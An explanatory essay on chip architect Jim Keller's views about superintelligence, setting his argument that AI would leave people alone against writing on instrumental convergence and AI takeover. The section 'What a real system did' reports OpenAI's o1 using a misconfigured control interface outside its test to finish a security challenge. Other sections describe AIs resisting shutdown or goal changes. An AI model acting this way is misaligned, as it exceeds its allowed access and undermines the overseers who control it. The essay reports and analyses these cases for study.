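# Jim Keller on artificial general intelligence and AI risk

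## Who is Jim Keller, and what does he think intelligence is?

Jim Keller is a computer chip architect and the chief executive of Tenstorrent, a Toronto company that sells chips and servers for running artificial intelligence (AI). At AMD he worked on the K7, K8 and Zen processor designs, and Zen made the company a serious competitor to Intel again. At Apple he worked on the A4 and A5, which powered early iPads and iPhones. He also co-wrote the specification for x86-64, the instruction set of most desktop and server computers. In 2016 he joined Tesla to lead hardware engineering for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and in 2018 he moved to Intel, where he stayed until 2020. He then joined Tenstorrent as chief technology officer, as *Jim Keller Becomes CTO at Tenstorrent* reported in January 2021, and later became chief executive.

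Tenstorrent's business depends on demand for AI hardware. Wheatley (2026), in *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B*, reported that the company raised $1.5 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6.2 billion. Ward-Foxton (2026), in *Jim Keller*, an interview for the trade publication EE Times, reported that it is aiming for a stock market listing. Keller therefore has a commercial reason to want people to feel at ease with AI. He held much the same views in 2020, before he joined Tenstorrent, but Intel, where he worked then, also sold chips.

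Those views come mostly from three long podcast conversations. Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who hosts an interview show, spoke to Keller in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jim Keller* (2020), when Keller was at Intel, and again in a 2021 episode, soon after Keller moved to Tenstorrent. In The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast's *AI* (2022), he was questioned by Jordan Peterson, a psychologist and Keller's brother-in-law, and Jonathan Pageau, an icon carver who lectures on religious symbolism. It came out on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of the audience had probably never used a language model. All three conversations are informal and the transcripts are machine-made, so individual words deserve less weight than the overall argument.

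Keller began the 2022 conversation with the caveat that he is technically a computer architect and not an AI researcher, with skills that run from "around the atom up to the program". Later, when Peterson asked what he saw ten years out, he answered that he was "a computer guy" watching with some fascination. He still gives interviews, but they tend to be about his work. Ward-Foxton's, from June 2026, is about memory, networking and customers, and an undated episode of the Computer Architecture Podcast is about chip design and running teams. No public discussion of AI risk by Keller since 2022 has surfaced, but that is little evidence of what he thinks now.

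Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers and users intend. Keller uses little of this vocabulary, but in 2020 he said that superintelligence "seems likely". When Fridman asked whether he worried about existential threats from it, he said "No, not really", because he expects such machines to be interested in different things than we are.

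### Thinking as computation

Superintelligence seems likely to Keller mainly because he suspects that brains compute and sees no limit to computation. He expressed both views on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, answering "Probably" when Fridman asked whether it was possible that everything the mind does is computation.

He was much more careful about the brain itself. He told Fridman that brains are hard to compare with computers because people do not understand how brains work. A conventional computer stores data in one place and fetches it to do simple operations elsewhere, whereas the brain seems to mix memory and processing together. As far as he knew, nobody could say what computation a single neuron performs. He also left open whether brains are "magical". He said the physical evidence is against it, although many people's experience of their own minds suggests otherwise. He suspected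 that brains are not magical, but he liked the idea that they might be and that engineers might still build better ones using more computation.

He never defines "magical". He seems to mean whatever a physical description of the brain would leave out, perhaps consciousness, which he declined to explain ("Nobody really knows"). He can leave this open when discussing AI risk, because a machine that plans, invents and persuades better than people would matter enormously whether or not it was conscious.

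Machine learning, the practice of fitting a program's behaviour to data instead of writing out the rules, changed Keller's sense of what computers can do. In an ordinary program, he explained in 2022, the instruction "A equals B plus C" shuffles ones and zeros that mean nothing to the machine. A language model turns words, images and ideas into a common space and operates on those ideas. He said it "seems to have an understanding" of its words.

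Keller gives the standard account of how such a system learns. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Engineers give it an input and compare its output, which is garbage at first, with the answer they expect. The difference is the error, and a procedure called backpropagation divides that error among the layers and adjusts each weight slightly so that the next answer is a little better. After training on enough images, the network can find a cat in a picture it has never seen, which Keller said had somewhat astonished him. A language model does the same with text, predicting the next word, adding it to the input and predicting again.

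Keller argued that babies learn this way too. At first their neurons fire more or less at random. Then the child starts predicting what objects will do, and updates its model when an object does something else. Pageau objected that a baby is trying to live. Keller replied that the neurons are trying to reduce the error, not to live.

That reply changes the subject from the infant to its neurons. Pageau's claim was about the whole child, and a whole can have aims that its parts lack. If a child built from error-reducing neurons ends up wanting to survive, we can't conclude that a network will want nothing just because it was built by reducing error. Peterson raised a related worry, that people desire things as well as expect them. Keller responded with the example of a bird flying past someone idle on a beach. That person predicts the bird's path without caring where it goes, while someone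 afraid of birds predicts the same path but watches more closely. On this view, desires are context for prediction. Keller even suggested that a model's error could be called its emotional state, though he labelled that speculation.

Keller also doesn't regard the human brain as a finished design. In the 2021 Lex Fridman Podcast conversation, he complained that people can hold only about seven numbers in their heads, and asked why they can't hold a hundred or a million, or see in four or eight dimensions. Fridman suggested that such limits might be essential to intelligence, and Keller granted that it was hard to say. He was surer about physics, which he said neural networks will probably come to understand in ways that people cannot. He said physics had already passed through habit, gods, reasoning, equations and programs, and he saw no reason for the sequence to stop at a level humans could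 follow.

### AlphaGo and the source of the goals

Keller's best evidence that machines can go beyond human knowledge is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016. In Keller's account, there were two ways to train the model. One was to feed it a huge database of good human games, which worked fairly well. The other was to let two simulated players make random moves against each other, record the moves that won, train on those, and repeat. The play started out horrible and ended up better than any human's. Keller said people are limited by what they know, whereas the models could explore at random and "go very far".

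Keller conflates two systems here. The original AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and used no human games. The correction helps his case, since AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player. A more important limitation of the example is that the rules of Go determine exactly who won each game, so a program can learn from millions of games without anyone judging the results. Much of what we want from an intelligent system, such as good advice or a fair policy, can't be scored this way.

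Pageau made a similar complaint. People rate a model's answers as good or bad, he said, so the intelligence still comes from humans, and so does what he called the "care", the sense of what is worth pursuing. When Keller brought up AlphaGo, Pageau pointed out that it had experimented towards winning the game, a goal somebody had chosen.

Keller answered that a system can experiment towards all kinds of things, not only winning at Go. He said humans also get their standards from outside, adjusting throughout their lives to error signals from family, school, culture and religion. Well-trained models can also train other models, he added, so the human teacher may no longer be needed. When Pageau concluded that AI would always remain an extension of human intelligence, Keller replied, "That won't be true at all." He thought an AI could develop a goal that people would find incomprehensible, and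 compared this to mathematicians, who already pursue adventures that 99.99% of humans cannot follow.

Peterson then turned from goals to data, arguing that photographs on the internet show what people find useful and are framed and focused for human eyes, so a model trained on them inherits a human point of view. Keller agreed that the pictures reflect our biology, but said each one also records far more about physical reality than the photographer noticed, which is why software can rebuild a three-dimensional room from a flat image.

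Keller has the stronger argument about knowledge in this exchange. AlphaGo Zero found strong moves that no human had taught it, which contradicts Pageau's claim that the intelligence comes from people. The question of goals is less clear. Keller shows that a machine can reach superhuman skill with a borrowed goal, and that people borrow their goals too. He doesn't show where a machine's goals would come from once people stopped supplying them, or what they would be. His reasons for expecting no conflict with AI depend heavily on what those goals are.

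### The ten-year forecast

Keller also estimated when a computer would match human intelligence. When Pageau remarked that developing AI takes immense amounts of money, energy and time, Keller called that "a transient thing". He said that supercomputers used to cost millions of dollars and now a phone is one, and that the fall from millions of dollars to $10 takes about 30 years. He then described a friend who had scraped the internet and trained a language model on a relatively small computer. He said that in ten years, around 2032, the computer this friend could easily afford "would be as smart as a human", and the model could go on Amazon, buy a hundred more and copy itself.

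He gave the numbers behind this at the start of the same conversation. The brain does about 10^18 operations a second (a billion billion). A phone's processor does perhaps 10^10, or "maybe 100 billion" (10^11) with the GPU. A GPU is a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI, and from the context he probably meant the one in the phone. The big computers at OpenAI or Google did about 10^16, within a factor of 100 of the brain. He warned that the brain figure "could be completely wrong" and that estimates differ by a couple of orders of magnitude. Two transcripts, The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast's *AI* and Petersonsphere's *AI*, agree on these figures. The second breaks off partway through the price remark and omits the ten-year forecast, so the first is the only source for both.

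On Keller's own trend, cheaper hardware alone would not close the gap between 10^11 and 10^18 by 2032. If "millions" means $1 million, a fall to $10 over 30 years is a factor of 100,000, or about 46 per decade (the cube root of 100,000). Starting from $10 million, it would be 100 per decade. The gap is a factor of ten million, so a 46-fold improvement would still fall short by a factor of about 215,000. Even 46-fold may be generous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computation per dollar at about 1.3 times a year, which compounds to only 14-fold in ten years.

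Better algorithms would have to supply the rest, at roughly 3.4-fold a year for ten years. That is fast, but perhaps not too fast. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that each year developers need about a sixth of the computation to train a model to the same level. To compare models that never took the same tests, they gave every model *m* a capability *C* and every benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, and supposed that

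score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A single number for capability is a simplification, as they concede, though it predicts most scores tolerably well.

Sixfold software progress a year comes to about 60 million-fold over ten years, far more than Keller needs, but sixfold is a high estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an older figure of about threefold. Combined with Keller's price trend, sixfold progress closes the gap in a little over seven years, threefold in about eleven and twofold in about fifteen. So on his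 own inputs, the forecast depends on how fast software improves, and he did not mention software when he gave it.

His inputs were off, however, in a direction that helps his argument. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale for $1,599 in October 2022, could do more than 10^14 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, a thousand times Keller's GPU figure. His brain figure may also be too high. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared several ways of estimating it, including counting signals between neurons and scaling up from artificial systems that do the same task as a known part of the brain. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough, given the right software, and put less than a 10% chance on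 needing more than 10^21. Keller's 10^18 falls between these figures, a thousand times higher than 10^15.

| Affordable machine in 2022 | Brain | Gap | Left after 46-fold cheaper hardware | Software gain needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 (Keller) | 10^18 (Keller) | 10,000,000 | about 215,000 | 3.4-fold |
| 10^14 (gaming card) | 10^18 (Keller) | 10,000 | about 215 | 1.7-fold |
| 10^14 (gaming card) | 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 10 | none | none |

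All of this arithmetic treats matching the brain's speed as matching its intelligence, and the machines of 2022 are already evidence against that, so the bottom row is not good news for the forecast. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, does about 3 × 10^14 low-precision operations a second, so Keller's 10^16 for the largest AI computers amounts to about 32 of them. The leading laboratories were training models on thousands of such chips. At peak speed those clusters had already reached 10^18 operations a second, but their models still lost track of a long text, as Keller himself observed. The forecast depends mostly on Carlsmith's condition about having the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create. Estimates of algorithmic progress measure how quickly software is improving, but not how much it needed to improve.

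Keller also said that his friend could *train* such a model "pretty easily", but training is a much bigger job than running one. A machine that matches the brain's speed would need twenty years to do as many operations as a twenty-year-old's brain has done. To train the model in weeks on an affordable computer, either the hardware or the learning method would have to be hundreds of times better still.

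Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 put very capable AI well before 2032, though on the largest computers and not on a cheap one. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their capability scale to October 2028 and got systems that could complete tasks taking a person about 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. The term means AI that programs so well that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The project's delayed second-quarter update shortened its timelines only slightly. An automated coder need not be as smart as a human at everything, but if the 2028 date is about right, Keller's ten years may prove too long for the most advanced systems. A machine as smart as a human that his friend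 could easily afford would come some time after the first one, and 2032 is still a reasonable guess for that.

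## Why does he not expect superintelligent AI to turn on people?

Keller explained his 2020 answer about existential threats from AI, "No, not really", by pointing to how different creatures already live side by side. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that smart people have their niche, and so do craftsmen, ordinary people and animals. He suspected that something astronomically different from us would have its own interests. He asked why a machine ten times smarter than people would want to "track us all down", and didn't think our liking for coffee at Starbucks was a plausible reason. Nor was it obvious to him why such a machine would fight us over "some square foot of dirt".

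He made the same argument on The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast in 2022, after Pageau said that what he was describing sounded extremely dangerous to the existence of humans. Keller replied that nobody wakes up thinking they have to stamp out all the cats. He said that cats do cat things, ants do ant things, and very smart mathematicians do mathematics. Pageau had earlier brought up Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films that fights people to survive. Keller thought the image was full of hidden assumptions, and said that humans are the ones who are "unbelievably competitive".

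He never set the reasoning out formally, and he called it a guess. Pieced together from the conversations, the separate-interests argument runs:

1. Different kinds of mind occupy different niches and mostly pursue their own concerns.
2. A mind much smarter than ours would have interests far from ours.
3. Energy, matter and space are abundant.
4. So a superintelligence and humanity would have little to fight over, and it would probably leave us alone.

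Abundance is the premise hardest to attribute to Keller. In 2022 he said that the land looks mostly empty from an airplane, that an amazing amount of energy is available, and that the Earth could support a trillion people, plus a trillion AIs. But he was explaining why the future could be good, not why AI would be peaceful. Peterson connected abundance to peace by suggesting that films like The Terminator assume a fixed stock of resources for machines and people to fight over. Keller just said "Yeah" and moved on to weapons. Still, his remark about the square foot of dirt makes little sense unless dirt is plentiful.

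### The Culture novels

Keller's picture of coexistence comes from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans share a rich interstellar society with AIs, some less intelligent than the smartest humans and some vastly more intelligent. As Keller described it in 2022, they live in harmony because humans pursue human goals and the very smart AIs pursue their own. Their goals are so far apart that they no longer overlap where the differences between them might have caused trouble.

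He had also described the books on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021. In them, he said, the smartest AIs spend most of their time in "infinite fun", creating arbitrary worlds in thought. One of them can talk to a million humans at once because humans are so slow, though it has no obvious reason to bother. Keller seems to call the AIs' interest in people "artificial", a device of the story, but the transcript is garbled here.

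That concession seriously weakens his argument. In Banks's novels, powerful AIs called Minds run the ships and habitats where people live, and they look after the inhabitants because they like having them around. Without that affection, people would depend for their air on an AI with other interests.

Even a life of pure thought needs hardware. In the same conversation, Keller recalled a science fiction story in which travellers reach a planet that has animals but no apparent intelligent life, then discover huge organic computers all over it, into which its intelligent beings have uploaded themselves. For Keller, the story illustrated how intelligent life moves on to something more interesting than three-dimensional space, but the computers still took up the planet. When Fridman doubted that infinite fun would stay fun, the reply (apparently Keller's, though the transcript doesn't label the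 speakers) was to imagine making a star or moving planets around. A being that did such things could kill everyone on Earth even if it had no interest in us.

### Harm without hatred

Safety researchers mostly agree with Keller that a superintelligence could have interests very different from ours. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could be extremely good at these and have no goal except counting the grains of sand on an island or calculating digits of pi forever. Like Keller, Bostrom warned against projecting human motives onto machines.

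They disagree about what follows from this. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful. The AI that only wants digits of pi will produce more of them if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on its own existence. It will also produce more if it still wants digits next year, so it has a reason to stop anyone changing its goal. More computers and energy would help too. Bostrom's list of such goals includes surviving, keeping one's final goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources.

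The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar case in two papers in 2008. He defined "basic drives" as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading, since it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without any drive to do so, because not filing would cause trouble that interfered with things they do want. This is a good answer to Keller's complaint about Skynet, because the machine in Bostrom's argument needs only a goal and the ability to plan, not a survival instinct or human competitiveness.

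These researchers fear that superintelligent AI would be indifferent to people. When people clear a forest for farmland, they destroy the habitat of the animals in it, though hardly anyone involved hates the animals. Keller's cats are a convenient example because people are fond of cats. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares uses horses instead. Their numbers fell dramatically after cars arrived and horses stopped being useful, and those that remain are there because some people enjoy having them around. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence.

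Keller himself came close to this point in 2021, when he called evolution "hyper competitive" but not "out of a sense of evil". Some variations simply work better than others. Viruses kill bacteria without malice, and he cited a figure, which he wasn't sure was true, that they kill a third of the ocean's bacteria every day.

Soares adds a reason for AI to turn on people that has nothing to do with resources. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. The first might find it easier to get rid of people than to monitor them indefinitely. It could still have that motive even if its interests differed from people's and it had empty land to use.

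### Why abundance might not protect the Earth

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argued against the claim that a superintelligence would leave us alone because the solar system is so large. He was answering advocates of faster AI development, not Keller, but Keller's claim is similar.

The Sun shines in every direction and the Earth catches very little of it. If the Earth has radius *R* and lies at distance *d* from the Sun, its share is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius *d*:

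π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), leaving a gap to keep the Earth lit would reduce its energy by less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky argues that the small size of this loss is not enough reason to expect it to leave the gap. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and although Arnault can afford to give you $77, he won't do so unless he wants to.

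The numbers are just as much a problem for Keller's argument if the AI does care about us. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky puts the power needed to sustain everyone at 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes far more power, but an AI that wanted us alive could manage it without the resources of a large solar system. Abundant resources don't give an AI a reason to support us, although they would make it easier.

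Perhaps people could trade with AIs for sunlight. In Keller's account of the Culture, humans and AIs work with each other, and economists have a well-known reason to expect trade even between very unequal partners. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that both gain from trade, although one is better at making everything. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

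But this calculation assumes that Sylvania will go on existing. It compares trading only with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking Sylvania's land. After cars arrived, horses could still do useful work, but it wasn't always worth the cost of their hay. A superintelligence could probably gain more by using the Earth's sunlight itself than people could offer in exchange for it.

Keller might reply that an AI could be satisfied with much less than a star. Yudkowsky's answer is partly that if a company's AI went off to live in the woods with one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. Customers pay for systems that persist with hard problems, so developers keep making more persistent ones. Persistence doesn't require passion, either. The chess program Stockfish contests every pawn because that is how it wins.

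But an AI can be persistent without having unlimited ambition. Stockfish plays hard to win, then stops when the game is over. Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect that limits on ambition would fail. An AI built to do as little as possible might create a successor without that restriction because doing so takes the least effort, and a goal with no limits on space, time or effort is simpler than one with limits added. Both reasons are plausible, but he only sketches them. He does establish that abundance alone gives an AI no reason to spare us.

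Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the fuller case for the danger in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, summarises the book's central claim that OpenAI and other companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that if they succeed, life on Earth will end. The book relies heavily on the point that training a network to perform well doesn't let developers choose the goals it ends up with. Keller also expects AI to have goals that people would find incomprehensible, but he finds this reassuring.

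The two authors object to rushing into a future with superhuman minds, but not to the minds themselves. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, an optimist's review, quotes a footnote in which they hope that life from Earth, including such minds, will eventually fill the stars "with fun and wonder". Keller would probably like that future.

### Would a little concern be enough?

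Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI, replied to Soares in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. With so little at stake, even a very faint preference for our survival would be enough for it to spare us. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that we would spend far more than that on protecting the environment or on people we barely care about. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and thinks they could easily include some slight concern for the civilisation that created it.

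This is the best way to fix Keller's argument, because it supplies the concern for people that the argument lacks. With that concern, abundance does help. Yudkowsky agrees that a tiny amount of concern would be enough. But in a question session for the podcast Bankless, published as *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he said that instilling a tiny amount is as hard as instilling complete concern. He compared it to a computer that runs Windows 11 only occasionally but still needs all of Windows 11. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he suspects it would then replace us with a version of us it liked better.

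They disagree about whether concern that an AI picked up by accident in training would be accurate enough to keep actual people alive. Nobody has evidence about this for a superintelligence, and Christiano is right that it is hard to justify being nearly certain of extinction.

He was much more worried than Keller, however, and put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. His leading scenario was a conflict between powerful AIs, each of which might seize resources from people to win. The separate-interests argument doesn't cover this scenario, since people could die in a war between AIs that had no conflict with humans.

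### How strong is the convergence thesis?

Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence predicts as much as Bostrom and Yudkowsky suppose. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

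He then tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, who is perfectly rational and whose desires are unknown. A function *D* represents her desires by giving a number *D*(*W*) to every way *W* the world might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes she likes better. Gallow draws *D* at random from all possible functions and offers Sia a choice among *n* acts. If rationality favoured none of them, she would have a 1/*n* chance of choosing each one. An act she is more likely to choose than that is convergent, in a very weak sense.

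Gallow found that Sia has three biases, towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her current desires, and acts that give her more choices later. Having more choices can mean having more power, but doesn't always. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources. He concluded that the three biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

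This gives Keller only limited support, because companies don't pick goals at random. They train systems to write software, run experiments or make money, and for most such goals a system does better if it keeps running and has more computing power. Gallow notes that training might give a system the goal of doing its task, but sets the point aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. In his best example against hoarding, Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, so acquiring resources would just keep you waiting. How reassuring this is depends on whether developers can keep goals that modest.

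In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also argues that the leading defences of convergence, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, are too weak to support the case for existential risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an agent can want power without wanting it enough to exterminate anyone. States, for example, seek power but don't destroy every competitor, perhaps because they value foreigners' welfare at least modestly.

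Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the convergence thesis has some truth but may not predict much, since we often can't say which option brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A superintelligence could well be one of them, so the thesis may be most reliable in the case Keller was asked about.

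These criticisms count against Yudkowsky's confidence that everyone would die, but they don't show that an AI with strange goals would leave us alone. Keller's view depends on something close to that.

### What a real system did

In 2024, OpenAI tested its model o1 on a computer security challenge that required breaking into a program and retrieving hidden text. A bug kept the program from starting. According to Yudkowsky's account of OpenAI's report, o1 scanned the network and found a badly configured control interface on the machine running the test. It used this to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. OpenAI had not asked o1 to take control of anything outside the challenge, but doing so was useful for finishing the task.

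The model first tried briefly to find out why the program wouldn't start, and launched the new copy only after failing to fix it. OpenAI added that its test infrastructure remained secure throughout. Yudkowsky traces the behaviour to o1's training, which reinforced chains of reasoning that reached correct answers. This taught the model to notice errors, back up and try another approach, and he argues that the same habits led it to work around the broken program.

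The model showed no apparent hostility toward OpenAI, yet it used a part of the company's system that the challenge was not about. So a system can go beyond what people intended without having hostile interests. But getting round a broken test is very different from accumulating resources or resisting shutdown, and better training may make such behaviour rarer. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would try to take over. OpenAI could also work out afterwards what o1 had done, which people might not be able to do with a system far smarter than they are.

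## How does he expect people to live and work alongside AI?

People would still have to live with something much smarter than themselves even if superintelligent AI left them alone. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Keller asked how you live in such a world if your self-esteem depends on being "the smartest local person". He guessed that about 0.1% of the population thinks that way. He said everyone else has been dealing with smarter people since birth.

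He argued much the same on The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast in 2022, when Pageau asked what drives anyone to create something that can supplant them. Keller replied that the average person is halfway up the human hierarchy and already lives among people who are smarter, richer or better connected. Very few people are at the top of anything. This is a fair answer to the worry that people couldn't bear to live with superior minds, but it doesn't answer Pageau's question about why anyone would want to build them.

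The 0.1% figure was off the cuff, and Keller's word "local" suggests it's too low. Plenty of people take pride in being the one in the family who understands computers, or the friend everyone asks about the law. They know better programmers and lawyers exist, but those experts aren't around to ask, whereas an AI on everyone's phone would be. When Fridman asked whether AI would leave people behind in a painful way, the reply (apparently Keller's) was that society is already painful for a large percentage of the population. If so, people haven't adapted to hierarchy as well as the 0.1% figure implies.

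A more serious problem is that the people above us are human. They need food and air as we do, and they also need other people. A billionaire needs employees and customers, and a general needs soldiers. Pageau called this sense of likeness "reciprocity", and asked how much of it could exist between people and superintelligences with their own goals. Keller answered that the Cold War stayed cold even though, he suspected, Americans thought the Russians weren't like them. But each side could destroy the other, and people might have no similar way to deter a superintelligence.

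People might have no leverage over AI's owners either. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, in an interview published by Luisa Rodriguez, said that whoever controls all the AIs in the future "does not need humans". Human hierarchies have room for less talented people partly because the most talented are short of time. A brilliant surgeon who would also make the best nurse can't do both jobs at once, but a company with enough computers could run as many copies of its best AI as it liked. Keller is probably right that most people can tolerate not being the smartest, but they have always done so while others still needed them.

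### Skilled work

Keller thinks people enjoy complicated work that they are good at. In 2020 he compared most engineering to making a violin, where the maker picks the wood, sands it, glues it and waits for the right day to put on the finish. He said simple, repetitive work isn't that satisfying, but difficult steps are once you have mastered them. The work needn't be prestigious. He dug ditches in college, got really good at it and liked it.

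His main example was the car assembly line, which he knew from Tesla. He said the workers really like the work, which many people think is rote, and that it is harder than driving a car. Workers fitting the trim have to attach it in 25 places in a minute and a half while the car is moving. One day he came in and found the line shut down and some of the workers upset, because they had reorganised their work and expected to set a record for cars built in a day.

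If robots did this work better, people would still enjoy some of it. People still play chess, although computers have been better at it for decades, and Keller enjoyed digging ditches even though excavators exist. But the Tesla workers wanted to set a record building cars that somebody would drive, and they had a team and a wage. Tesla would have no reason to keep paying them, and few people would fit car trim as a hobby. They would lose more than people whose jobs gave them only money.

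Keller's own expectations for software support the same conclusion. In 2021 he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that good engineering is great craftsmanship, and that companies neglect it when they reward only invention. He admired brick sellers who can lovingly describe 50 kinds of brick. Yet Tenstorrent's *Divergence w/ Jim Keller in Bangalore*, an undated page from his time as president and chief technology officer, quotes him asking why anyone would want software with ten years of legacy in it instead of software "generated this week". If new software replaced old code in this way, the programmers who maintain that code, who are also craftsmen, would have much less work.

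He told Peterson and Pageau that people with nothing to fight for get "lazy and a little bit dopey". He also hoped that a larger share of people would have wealth, tools and opportunities, but he didn't explain how they would get the wealth if employers no longer needed them.

The economist Tyler Cowen is confident that people will have plenty to do. In *Human life in a post-AGI world*, a talk on his website, he predicts that they will be "drenched in meaning" because they will have to rebuild all human institutions, which will take a long time. This is plausible for courts and governments, since they need the consent of the people who live under them. But an AI that was better than us at skilled work could presumably design the new institutions too and leave people to approve them, which would be a poor substitute for building cars.

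### Working with AI on art and mathematics

Keller hoped people would work with AI as partners. In 2022 he said artists were already doing amazing things with it, and that a friend had trained a language model on Shakespeare and used it to write "pretty good" screenplays. He also imagined AI scientists travelling the world with infrared and radio cameras. One might observe the Sun for a month and then report that it was very different from what anybody had thought.

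He expected such partnerships to blur the line between human and artificial intelligence until the term "artificial intelligence" no longer made sense. In 2021 he had also speculated that changing the brain itself might let future humans have many identities and do more things in parallel. Such changes would blur the line much more than a partnership would, since a mathematician who works with an AI is still a mathematician with a collaborator.

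Mathematics is the partnership between people and AI that we can check best. Keller said you could imagine an AI working with mathematicians, coming up with "very novel math ideas" and then interacting with them. Four years later, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), by the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Vassilevska Williams said in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it.

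The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A well-known method takes about *n*² steps, and computer scientists had widely assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The new algorithm lowers it from 2 to 1.9992. The paper also lowers the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM improvement would save only about 1% of the steps, even ignoring any extra overhead:

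*n*² / *n*^1.9992 = (10⁶)^0.0008 ≈ 1.011

The result matters because researchers had relied on these two assumptions to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster than they are now. It's also close to what Keller imagined, since the AI had a new idea and people still had something to add, though it's unclear how long that will last.

The month before, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were going about this. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that the companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, a solution is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal of mathematicians.

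Mathematicians come to understand a proof partly by simplifying it, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did. A company that wants to show off its model has less reason to wait for that work. Keller also expects AI to understand physics in ways that people cannot, and if he is right about mathematics too, people may end up with results they can check and use but not understand. That would be a much more limited partnership than the one he described.

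### A trillion humans and a trillion AIs

Keller expects intelligence to become more varied as it grows. When Pageau brought up the beast in the Book of Revelation, whose speaking image people worship, Keller called such a thing "inherently dull", like a totalitarian society where everybody has to wear the same shirt. He didn't think unlimited intelligence would be a "shiny thing that tells everybody what to do".

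But a dictatorship can take hold even if it is dull. Keller may have recognised this, because he called the more varied future worth working and fighting for.

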